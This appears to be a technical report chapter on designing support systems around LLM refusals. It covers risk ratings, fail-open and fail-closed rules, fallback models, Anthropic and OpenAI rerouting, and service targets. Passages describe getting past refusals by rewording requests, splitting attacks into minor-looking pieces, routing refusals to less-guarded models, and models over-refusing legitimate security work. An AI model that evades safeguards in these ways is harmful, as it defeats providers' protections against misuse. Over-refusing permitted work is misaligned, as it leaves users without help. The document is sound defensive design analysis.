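Money figures are even harder to find when the possible harm is an attack on someone else. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, February 2026) uses graded ratings instead. Security experts wrote prompts ranging from harmless to malicious and rated them, ignoring whatever the user said about their purpose. They then looked for pairs of prompts that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions, and revised the ratings until they found no more obvious pairs, ending up with five ratings.

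| Rating | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the response would carry out |
| Offensive risk | How likely and severe the harm would be, including how hard it would be to reverse |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response would supply |
| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve someone's security |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often people with honest purposes make such requests |

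Four versions of one request illustrate the rating for contribution. Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack. Scanning it for common vulnerabilities makes a minimal contribution, and writing exploits for any that turn up makes a meaningful one. If the model also found targets and ran the exploits against them, it would complete nearly the whole attack.

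The experts' ratings can differ for requests that a list of attack techniques would group together. For example, two prompts ask how to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard attack catalogues classify them identically, but the experts rated the Windows request as low risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request as medium risk and quite uncommon.

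The decision to answer a request depends on how much risk an organisation will tolerate as well as on the ratings, so Linder, Segal and colleagues give three example policies. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse to suggest security improvements to the settings that direct traffic to a company's website, because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though the response would contribute almost nothing to an attack. The researchers describe this policy as certain to be overly restrictive. A less strict policy answers one class of medium-risk request with significant defensive benefit if legitimate users make such requests quite often, and refuses that class if such requests are uncommon.

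In the threshold rule's terms, the ratings for risk, contribution and complexity roughly correspond to L, and those for benefit and frequency to B. One important difference is that the framework assesses harm for a single response but adds up benefit over all users and requests. Elkan's warning about baselines applies here, because comparing one response's harm with everyone's benefit would favour answering. To compare the two fairly, a provider would also need to know how often attackers make the request. The researchers suggest adding such a rating in future and think that the ratio of offensive to defensive use, which would supply the missing p, may matter more than the frequency of defensive use alone.

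The framework also has no automatic way to rate prompts, and experts sometimes disagreed on ratings, especially for frequency, which they judged from experience in their own jobs. Because each prompt is rated separately, an attacker can split an attack into pieces that all look minor. The researchers recommend additional controls that examine a user's requests together. For now, the framework is probably most useful for writing and checking policies, because anyone using it to draft a rule must state how the rule would hinder defenders.

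### Impact levels when there are no prices

An operator that cannot defend a dollar figure may still be able to say whether a loss would be minor or disastrous. The scheme in NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004) asks US agencies to do this for confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. An agency rates the potential impact of losing each one:

- Low means a limited adverse effect, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to individuals.
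- Moderate means a serious adverse effect, such as significant harm to individuals that involves no loss of life or life-threatening injury.
- High means a severe or catastrophic adverse effect, such as loss of life or an organisation's inability to perform one of its main functions.

NIST illustrates the scheme with the first four kinds of information in the following table. The last row comes from NIEF (2021), a US federation for exchanging identity information, which repeats NIST's recommendation for emergency response.

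| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information on a web server | Not applicable | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sensitive investigative records | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Sensor data at a power plant | Not applicable | High | High |
| Emergency-response information | Low | High | High |

Only confidentiality can be rated "not applicable", because some information isn't secret. The standard treats any loss of the use of information as at least limited harm. In the threshold rule, B is therefore above zero even when a leak would do no harm and L is zero.

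An operator can set a filter's behavior by comparing the confidentiality and availability levels for each kind of request. If confidentiality has the higher level, the filter should fail closed and block doubtful replies, as with the investigative records. If availability has the higher level, it should fail open and let them through, as with public information. If the levels are equal, the operator can send the case to a person or, when both are low, choose the cheaper option. A filter that fails open should still leave integrity protected. Emergency-response information has a high integrity level because wrong instructions can be as dangerous as none, so a service that bypasses a broken secrecy filter should still check that the advice is correct.

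The levels are crude because two "moderate" losses may differ greatly in size and the levels don't account for probability. The comparison therefore works best when a leak is neither very likely nor very unlikely. An operator that knows leaks are extremely rare should be more willing to release the reply than the levels alone would justify.

Rating a whole system at once can also block harmless requests. Under the standard, a system takes the highest level of any information it holds. If the support desk stores a few highly sensitive records, the whole desk rates as high for confidentiality, and an operator that applied this rating to every email would fail closed on questions about opening hours. The operator should therefore rate each kind of request separately. Occasionally a system needs a higher rating than its contents. In NIST's power-plant example, the managers raised the control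 system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate because disclosing how the system worked could do harm, although the sensor readings were not secret.

### How each kind of request should fail

One message may contain several kinds of request. The customer with the stolen account might ask how the thief got in, what he has bought and whether the desk can freeze her card. Explaining how such thefts work takes only public information, while the list of purchases is a personal record. The desk can reverse a freeze, so it can reasonably freeze the card while still checking who she is, although a stranger could exploit this to inconvenience her for a few hours. Moving her balance to a new account may be irreversible and should wait for a person.

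The table below applies when a control has broken down or cannot reach a decision. Its recommendations assume typical costs, and an operator whose costs are unusual should redo the calculation.

| Type of request | When in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public information, such as opening hours | Fail open | The reply contains no secret, so a block has a cost and prevents no leak. This holds only if the model has no private records in its context. |
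| Personal records, such as an account history | Fail closed | Nobody can recall a disclosed record, while most customers can try again after proving who they are. |
| Irreversible actions, such as a large transfer or the deletion of an account | Go to a person | A wrong action may be permanent, and a flat refusal may leave the customer stuck. A short wait usually costs less than either. |
| Emergency support, such as first-aid instructions | Fail open, and alert a person | Delay can cost a life, and the information is rarely secret. Other people's records stay closed, and checks on the accuracy of the advice stay on. |
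| Severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon | Fail closed | The harm could be vast and permanent and would fall on people outside the service. Qualified researchers with borderline requests need a separate route to approval. |

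## Designing systems that stay usable when a model declines

When a support desk fails closed, it protects a customer's record but doesn't answer her question. Her email can still reach a person or program that can help if the operator decided beforehand what should happen after a refusal.

### Giving refusals a place in the schema

The support desk's schema has fields for a department and a draft reply, so it can describe only a success. The operator can add a field for the outcome and make every other program read that field first. The record for the stolen-account email might then look like this:

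```
{
  "outcome": "declined",
  "department": "account security",
  "reply": null,
  "handled_by": "keyword rule",
  "next_step": "clerk phones the customer within 15 minutes"
}
```

Other permitted outcomes could be "answered", "partly answered" and "failed", with "failed" covering outages and unreadable output. The rules for the remaining fields should depend on the outcome. An answered email must have a non-blank reply, and a declined one must have a next step. Providers' structured-output modes support only some schema features, so the operator's code may have to enforce these rules.

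The model can choose "declined" only when it writes the record itself. If a classifier stops the response, the operator's software has to create the record from the provider's refusal label. The programs that read the record can then handle both cases the same way.

A model may ignore the option to decline and invent an answer, as in Usman's tests. It might also decline emails that it could have answered, so the operator should test the new schema on both emails the model can answer and emails it can't.

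### Answering the safe part of a request

Often only part of an answer would be risky. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, to give what it calls a "safe-complete" response in such cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model gives the most helpful answer it can without the high-risk details, and it complies fully with lower-risk security requests. A model with this training could tell the customer how to lock her account and recognise a fraudulent message without explaining how to write one.

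Partial answers can be hard to tell from poor ones. In an OpenAI test of the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or safe-completed 30% of the questions, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI attributes an apparent dip in GPT-5.2-thinking's score to those responses, but someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model knew less.

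A clerk at the support desk could make a similar mistake. If the model lists three suspicious payments and withholds a fourth, the clerk may assume the list is complete, and the record is then wrong as well as incomplete. A "partly answered" record should therefore identify what the model left out.

The operator can also split an email that asks several questions into separate requests, so that if a classifier blocks one, the others can still go through. Attackers can split requests too, a risk that OpenAI calls under-studied, so the operator should keep the pieces under one case number and apply its limits to the whole case.

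### Choosing a second route

If the model declines the whole email, the operator can fall back on a fixed rule, another model or a person.

A fixed rule is the cheapest fallback. For example, the support desk could send any email containing "hacked" or "stolen" to account security. The rule can't draft a reply, but it can assign the ticket to a department. It suits cyber classifier refusals unusually well, because the words that trigger the classifier are often the ones that identify the right department.

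A second model can draft the reply, but only if it doesn't refuse the same emails. Suppose the first model wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate emails. If the second also refuses 1%, independently of the first, the share that both refuse is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. That is about 10 of the desk's 99,900 legitimate emails a day. If the second model instead refuses 60% of the emails that the first refused, the share is

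0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006,

or 0.6%, which is about 600 emails. In both cases the second model could have the same overall false-refusal rate of 1%, so a published rate won't tell the operator how well a model would work as a fallback. Staff can measure this by collecting refused emails that a reviewer judged legitimate and sending them to the candidate. If it refuses 120 of 200, the estimate is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points.

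Different models will probably refuse some of the same requests, because they react to similar vocabulary. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the commercial models that Hugging Face tried during its investigation as Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that both largely refused. It also describes an exercise at ExtraHop, a threat-detection company, in which many models refused to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw. When the engineers described the same investigation as unusual network behaviour and set out the steps, most of the models completed it, but one major model refused every version. Neither account measures how often two models refuse the same request.

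A fallback model also gives attackers a second chance. Suppose each model answers 5% of the desk's 100 daily hostile emails, independently of the other, and every answer causes a leak. The table uses the earlier costs of $500 per leak and $20 per blocked legitimate email.

| Fallback | Legitimate emails left unanswered | Hostile emails answered | Effect on daily losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 5 | – |
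| Independent model with the same error rates | 10 | 9.75 | About $17,400 lower |
| Model that repeats 60% of the false refusals | 599 | 9.75 | About $5,600 lower |
| Model that never refuses | 0 | 100 | About $27,500 higher |

Even a fallback with a lot of overlap is worth having at these prices, although it nearly doubles leaks. A fallback that never refuses leaves the desk as badly off as having no filter.

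Clerks can handle the remaining 599 emails, but at five minutes each, that would take about 50 hours of staff time a day. The desk might therefore reserve clerks for urgent topics and use the keyword rule to place the rest in ordinary queues.

### Anthropic's fallback system

Anthropic has a beta feature that lets operators request a fallback model in the original call. If the support desk uses the default setting and a classifier refuses an email, Anthropic chooses a second model based on the refusal category and runs the same email on it. The response includes the name of the model that answered and marks where the models switched.

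Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and each kind of harm, based on what the model can do. A less capable model may therefore be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one refuses, so falling back to the less capable model can be consistent with those safeguards. For some categories of request, Anthropic recommends no fallback. One is requests for the model's internal reasoning, where the operator has to change its prompt instead.

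The operator can also choose up to three fallback models, in the order they should be tried, but only from a list that Anthropic permits. According to *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to a testing program, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only permitted fallback for Claude Fable 5. An operator that wants to fall back to another company's model, perhaps because it is less likely to refuse the same requests, has to write the retry code itself.

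| What happens | What the operator receives |
|---|---|
| A classifier refuses, and the fallback model answers | The answer, with the name of the model that wrote it |
| A classifier refuses in a category without a recommended fallback | The refusal |
| A classifier refuses, and the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit | The refusal, with the name of a model to try directly |
| Every model on the operator's list refuses | The last model's refusal |
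| The first model is overloaded | An error, with no attempt at a fallback |

The system therefore doesn't protect against ordinary outages, so the operator needs a separate plan for those. It also doesn't cover batches, Claude Haiku 5.5, or calls to a model from inside a tool. Anthropic warns that error-recovery code often resends a request without the fallback setting, which removes the protection from the requests most likely to need it.

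An overloaded fallback is easy to miss in testing because refusals are normally rare. Anthropic tells operators to size the fallback model's rate limits for the refusals they expect, because otherwise fallbacks "degrade to refusals under load". The support desk's filter refuses about 46 emails in an average hour, so a limit of 300 an hour is enough for normal traffic but not for a surge. If a phishing campaign led 5,000 customers to write about stolen accounts in one hour, and the classifier refused 30% of their emails, the fallback model could take 300 of the 1,500 refused emails and the other 1,200 customers would get no answer.

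When a model refuses before producing any output, Anthropic charges for the refusal only in categories where it measures few false positives. If the model refused the stolen-account email as a cyber risk, the desk would pay only for the fallback's answer. After a refusal over biological harm, it would pay for both attempts. Anthropic also charges for both when the refusal comes partway through the output, whatever the category. It credits operators for the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model, except after a refusal by Haiku 5.5.

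Anthropic says it charges in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Under the exemption, Anthropic bears some of the cost of its less accurate classifiers, but only the price of processing the text, which is tiny compared with the $20 or more a blocked email might cost the operator. Free refusals still count against the operator's rate limits.

### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

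Operators have to request Anthropic's fallback, but OpenAI began switching models automatically in February 2026. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February, OpenAI announced that it might route requests with elevated cyber risk from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. The loss in performance depended on the task. GPT-5.2 scored 62.2% on a test of command-line work, against 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the two were only about a point apart on one software engineering test.

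OpenAI expected some wrong flags. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that the safeguards might affect developers doing security work while the company calibrated its classifiers. The system card describes a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a reasoning model then assesses how dangerous they are. In a test of the reasoning model, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were actually high-risk or harmful. It caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky responses. OpenAI accepted the false positives to catch as much as possible, and acknowledged that its safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent low-risk use".

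The test used deliberately difficult cases, including some that an earlier version got wrong, so its results don't show that most flags in ordinary use were wrong. But the system card also says that false positives are a problem for security as well as for users, because they fill the review queue and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

The complaints that followed were partly about the lack of notice. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a paying user wrote that Codex became slower one afternoon and seemed different. The user turned on detailed logging and found on 12 February that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI had disclosed the rerouting policy a week earlier, but the user had to read logs to learn that it was being applied to them. The rerouting later returned even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI.

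Later that month, OpenAI updated Codex to warn users about such downgrades and to send a notification that other programs could detect and display. The notification, added in the code change *Feat: add model reroute notification*, includes the names of the requested and replacement models and a reason, "high_risk_cyber_activity".

Other complaints were about wrong flags. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collects reports from users whose work had little to do with attacks, including one who was reorganising user-interface code and another who was preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. Vaughan adds that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. These reports establish that wrong flags occurred but not how often, and a user can't tell whether a wrong flag came from an overcautious classifier or from a fault in the system that applies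 the flags.

OpenAI's later design gives users more choice. With GPT-5.6, Codex displays a notice while it runs an additional safety check, and the user can wait or retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently. However, if OpenAI considers many of an account's recent requests risky, it may run the check on every request the account makes to certain models, whatever the subject.

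Rerouting can be better than refusing, since a weaker model may still complete the task. But if the system doesn't disclose the switch, users may trust the weaker model's answer as if it came from the stronger one, and the operator's audit records may name the wrong model. The operator should store which model it requested, which model answered, and why the request was rerouted. Anthropic's responses and the Codex notification now supply all three.

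### The "safety penalty" and who controls the model

Some security companies want defenders to stop depending on providers' decisions altogether. Cisco Talos argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, while attackers pick models that don't refuse them. It accepts that this "safety penalty" was justified when the leading commercial models were far ahead, but argues that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders now get little in return for the restrictions. It concludes that a security team needs either a fallback for refusals or a model that never refuses, with safeguards that the team controls, and sets out four ways to achieve this.

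| Option | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private hosting, on the organisation's own hardware or a dedicated cloud | No outside company can impose a refusal | High upfront cost, scarce expertise, and months of waiting for processors |
| Hosted open models, which another company runs | Similar control without owning hardware | Dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared capacity may bring back filters and data-sharing worries |
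| Hybrid fallback, in which a gateway sends refused requests to a smaller model | The team keeps the leading models for most work | The two models may read a request differently, and the team may have two systems to maintain |
| Shared infrastructure for a whole industry | Members split the cost and set the rules | Members must agree on those rules, and all may need the system at once |

Talos overstates some of the benefits. It says the hybrid option gives a "guaranteed response", but the smaller model can be overloaded, broken or wrong. Private hosting removes the provider's filters but not refusals the model learned in training. Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of one of the models Talos names as less restricted, refused most of the harmless protein-design prompts in the test by Weidener and colleagues.

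The hybrid fallback is probably the most practical option for a medium-sized organisation, because it can start with one task and a modest model. Shared infrastructure can be overloaded, just as an undersized fallback can, because an attack on a whole industry would lead every member to send requests at once.

In September 2026, TechTarget reported that vendors were building products along these lines. The Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 security companies formed in July, has proposed a design that separates a security team's data and governance from the models that process the data. Software can then replace a model that refuses a task while keeping the same access permissions. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that switching between large models, small specialist models and fixed automation gives a vendor more options when one of them doesn't complete the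 work.

Most of these sources have a commercial interest in recommending several models. Cisco, ExtraHop and the alliance's members sell security products, and a customer who believes that one provider's model is unreliable has a reason to buy a product that manages several. Omdia belongs to the same company as TechTarget. They may still be right, and Hugging Face's experience supports them, but the published case for several models rests mainly on anecdotes about refusals. TechTarget also cites tests by Palo Alto Networks in which no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities and the models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. This is a good reason to search for flaws with several models, but it doesn't show that their refusals overlap just as little.

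### Replacing the safeguards that a fallback removes

If an operator chooses a fallback model because it never refuses, the safeguard on the first model stops almost nothing. This design can even increase the risk, because the gateway sends the most suspicious requests to the least guarded model. An attacker who knows this could add alarming words to an email so that the gateway sends it to that model.

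Talos's answer is that the organisation should run its own safeguards. That is reasonable, but the organisation then has to build them before it switches the fallback on. At the support desk, they might work as follows:

- Access control: the fallback accepts emails only from customers who have proved who they are, and the software gives it only the fields that the reply needs.
- Logging: the desk records the email, the category of the refusal, both models and the final answer, where the fallback can't alter them.
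- Limits on use: each sender gets a few fallback attempts a day, and the fallback model can't move money or change an account.
- Review: a clerk reads every reply that contains personal records before it goes out, and a sample of the others.

Agents need stricter controls because they act as well as write. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, tells operators whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare each proposed action with the approved scope before the agent carries it out. The guide says they should deny anything unauthorised, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and block the action if nobody is available to review it. This last rule can make the system unavailable outside working hours, so a company that relies on it needs reviewers on call.

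For some requests, such as help with a biological weapon, the operator shouldn't provide a fallback. It can list the categories of refused requests that may go to the second model and let every other refusal stand.

The operator also has to protect its ordinary users from the provider's response to abusive ones. After suspicious activity, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to models that it rates as a high or critical cyber risk. The withdrawal can cover the whole organisation if the operator sends no identifier for each user, and the guide's appeals section mentions a seven-day period. If the operator does send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. A support desk that used such a model without identifiers could lose its service because of a few hostile senders.

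### Clearing the conversation

The system has to remove the refused message from the history, or the model may refuse everything that follows. But deleting the whole conversation can erase information the next model needs. If the first model froze the customer's card before a classifier stopped it, the system should keep the record of the freeze, or the second model may tell her the card still works.

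Under Anthropic's rules for conversations that switch models partway through an answer, the program keeps the text and any completed calls to tools that run on Anthropic's servers. It drops the first model's private reasoning and its requests to the operator's own tools. It leaves the marker for the switch in place, because removing it can make Anthropic's system reject the next message.

For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic tries to send messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model. This avoids a predictable refusal on every turn, but if the customer then asks about opening hours, the weaker model answers that too. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so the first model may receive another message and refuse again. For an unrelated question, the support desk would do better to start a new conversation.

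### Telling the user what to do next

A customer who receives a refusal needs to know how to get help. When a check ends in a block, OpenAI shows the notice "This content can't be shown", which doesn't tell her what to do next. OpenAI's help page is more useful because it explains that a notice doesn't in itself mean the user broke the rules, and suggests asking again with a narrower scope. If OpenAI keeps blocking clearly harmless work, users can send its support staff the exact message, the time, the request ID and a short description with sensitive details removed.

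That advice suits a developer better than a customer whose account a thief is emptying. For her, the support desk's message could read: "We couldn't answer this automatically. You can lock your account now with the button below. A member of staff will phone you by 3 p.m. about case 4471." This message puts the urgent step first, gives a deadline for the call and doesn't accuse her. The desk should use the same wording for every request of the same type, so that the message doesn't reveal, for example, whether an account is under investigation.

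Asking customers to reword their questions is a poor way to handle refusals. ExtraHop's engineers found a wording that worked because they understood the task and could keep experimenting. Even developers can't be sure that rewording will help. Vaughan recommends stating a project's defensive purpose in its standing instructions, but the students in the cyber-defence competition got more refusals when they said their work was defensive.

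### Counting refusals in the service target

How to score a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. When OpenAI checks whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't make the model seem less capable than it is. Under a service target, a false refusal counts as a failed request, and so does an answer that the customer or the software can't use.

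Suppose the support desk promises a usable answer within an hour to 99.5% of legitimate emails, which allows about 500 failures a day. With the fallback that repeats 60% of the false refusals, 599 legitimate emails a day still lack a usable answer, so the desk misses its target unless clerks answer at least 100 of them within the hour. Refusal labels don't show which refusals were false, so reviewers have to estimate the number of false refusals from a random sample.

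The desk should also report how many emails the first model answered without the fallback. Otherwise a classifier update could triple the refusals, and nobody would notice as long as the fallback kept answering. Anthropic advises operators to record each refusal and each fallback answer, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts. The desk should count messages that go straight to the fallback model separately, because they add to the fallback answers but not to the refusals, and ten of them could hide ten customers who got no answer.

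Reporting failure rates by topic, language and type of customer would reveal problems that an overall rate hides, such as a high rate of blocked emails about stolen accounts. Small groups need longer reporting periods, because one bad answer in a topic with 50 emails a week produces a 2% failure rate for that week.

Before release, developers can test the refusal path by replacing the model with a program that returns stored refusals of every type, including some that stop partway. They should check that each email reaches a real queue, that the customer gets the right message and that the next question works, then repeat the test at the volume of a phishing wave. Tests with a live model also need to separate refusals from failed attempts. By default, UK AISI's testing program sends refusals on for scoring, where they usually earn zero and each is, in the institute's words, "indistinguishable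 from a genuine failure of the task". Developers can make a refusal raise an error instead, but the first such error stops the whole test unless they change a second setting.

The operator also needs a leakage rate to compare with these results. Real leaks may go unnoticed, so staff can plant invented customer records, attack the system regularly and count how often it reveals a planted detail, including through the fallback. Finding no leaks in a small test is weak evidence, because the true rate could be as high as about 1% even after 300 independent attempts without a leak.

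Before releasing any change to the filter, the prompt or the fallback, the team should measure its effect on both the service target and leaks. A team would favour a fallback that never refuses if it watched only the service target, or one that refuses everyone if it watched only leaks. If a change improves one figure and worsens the other, the operator can compare the effects using its own estimates of what a leak and a blocked email cost.
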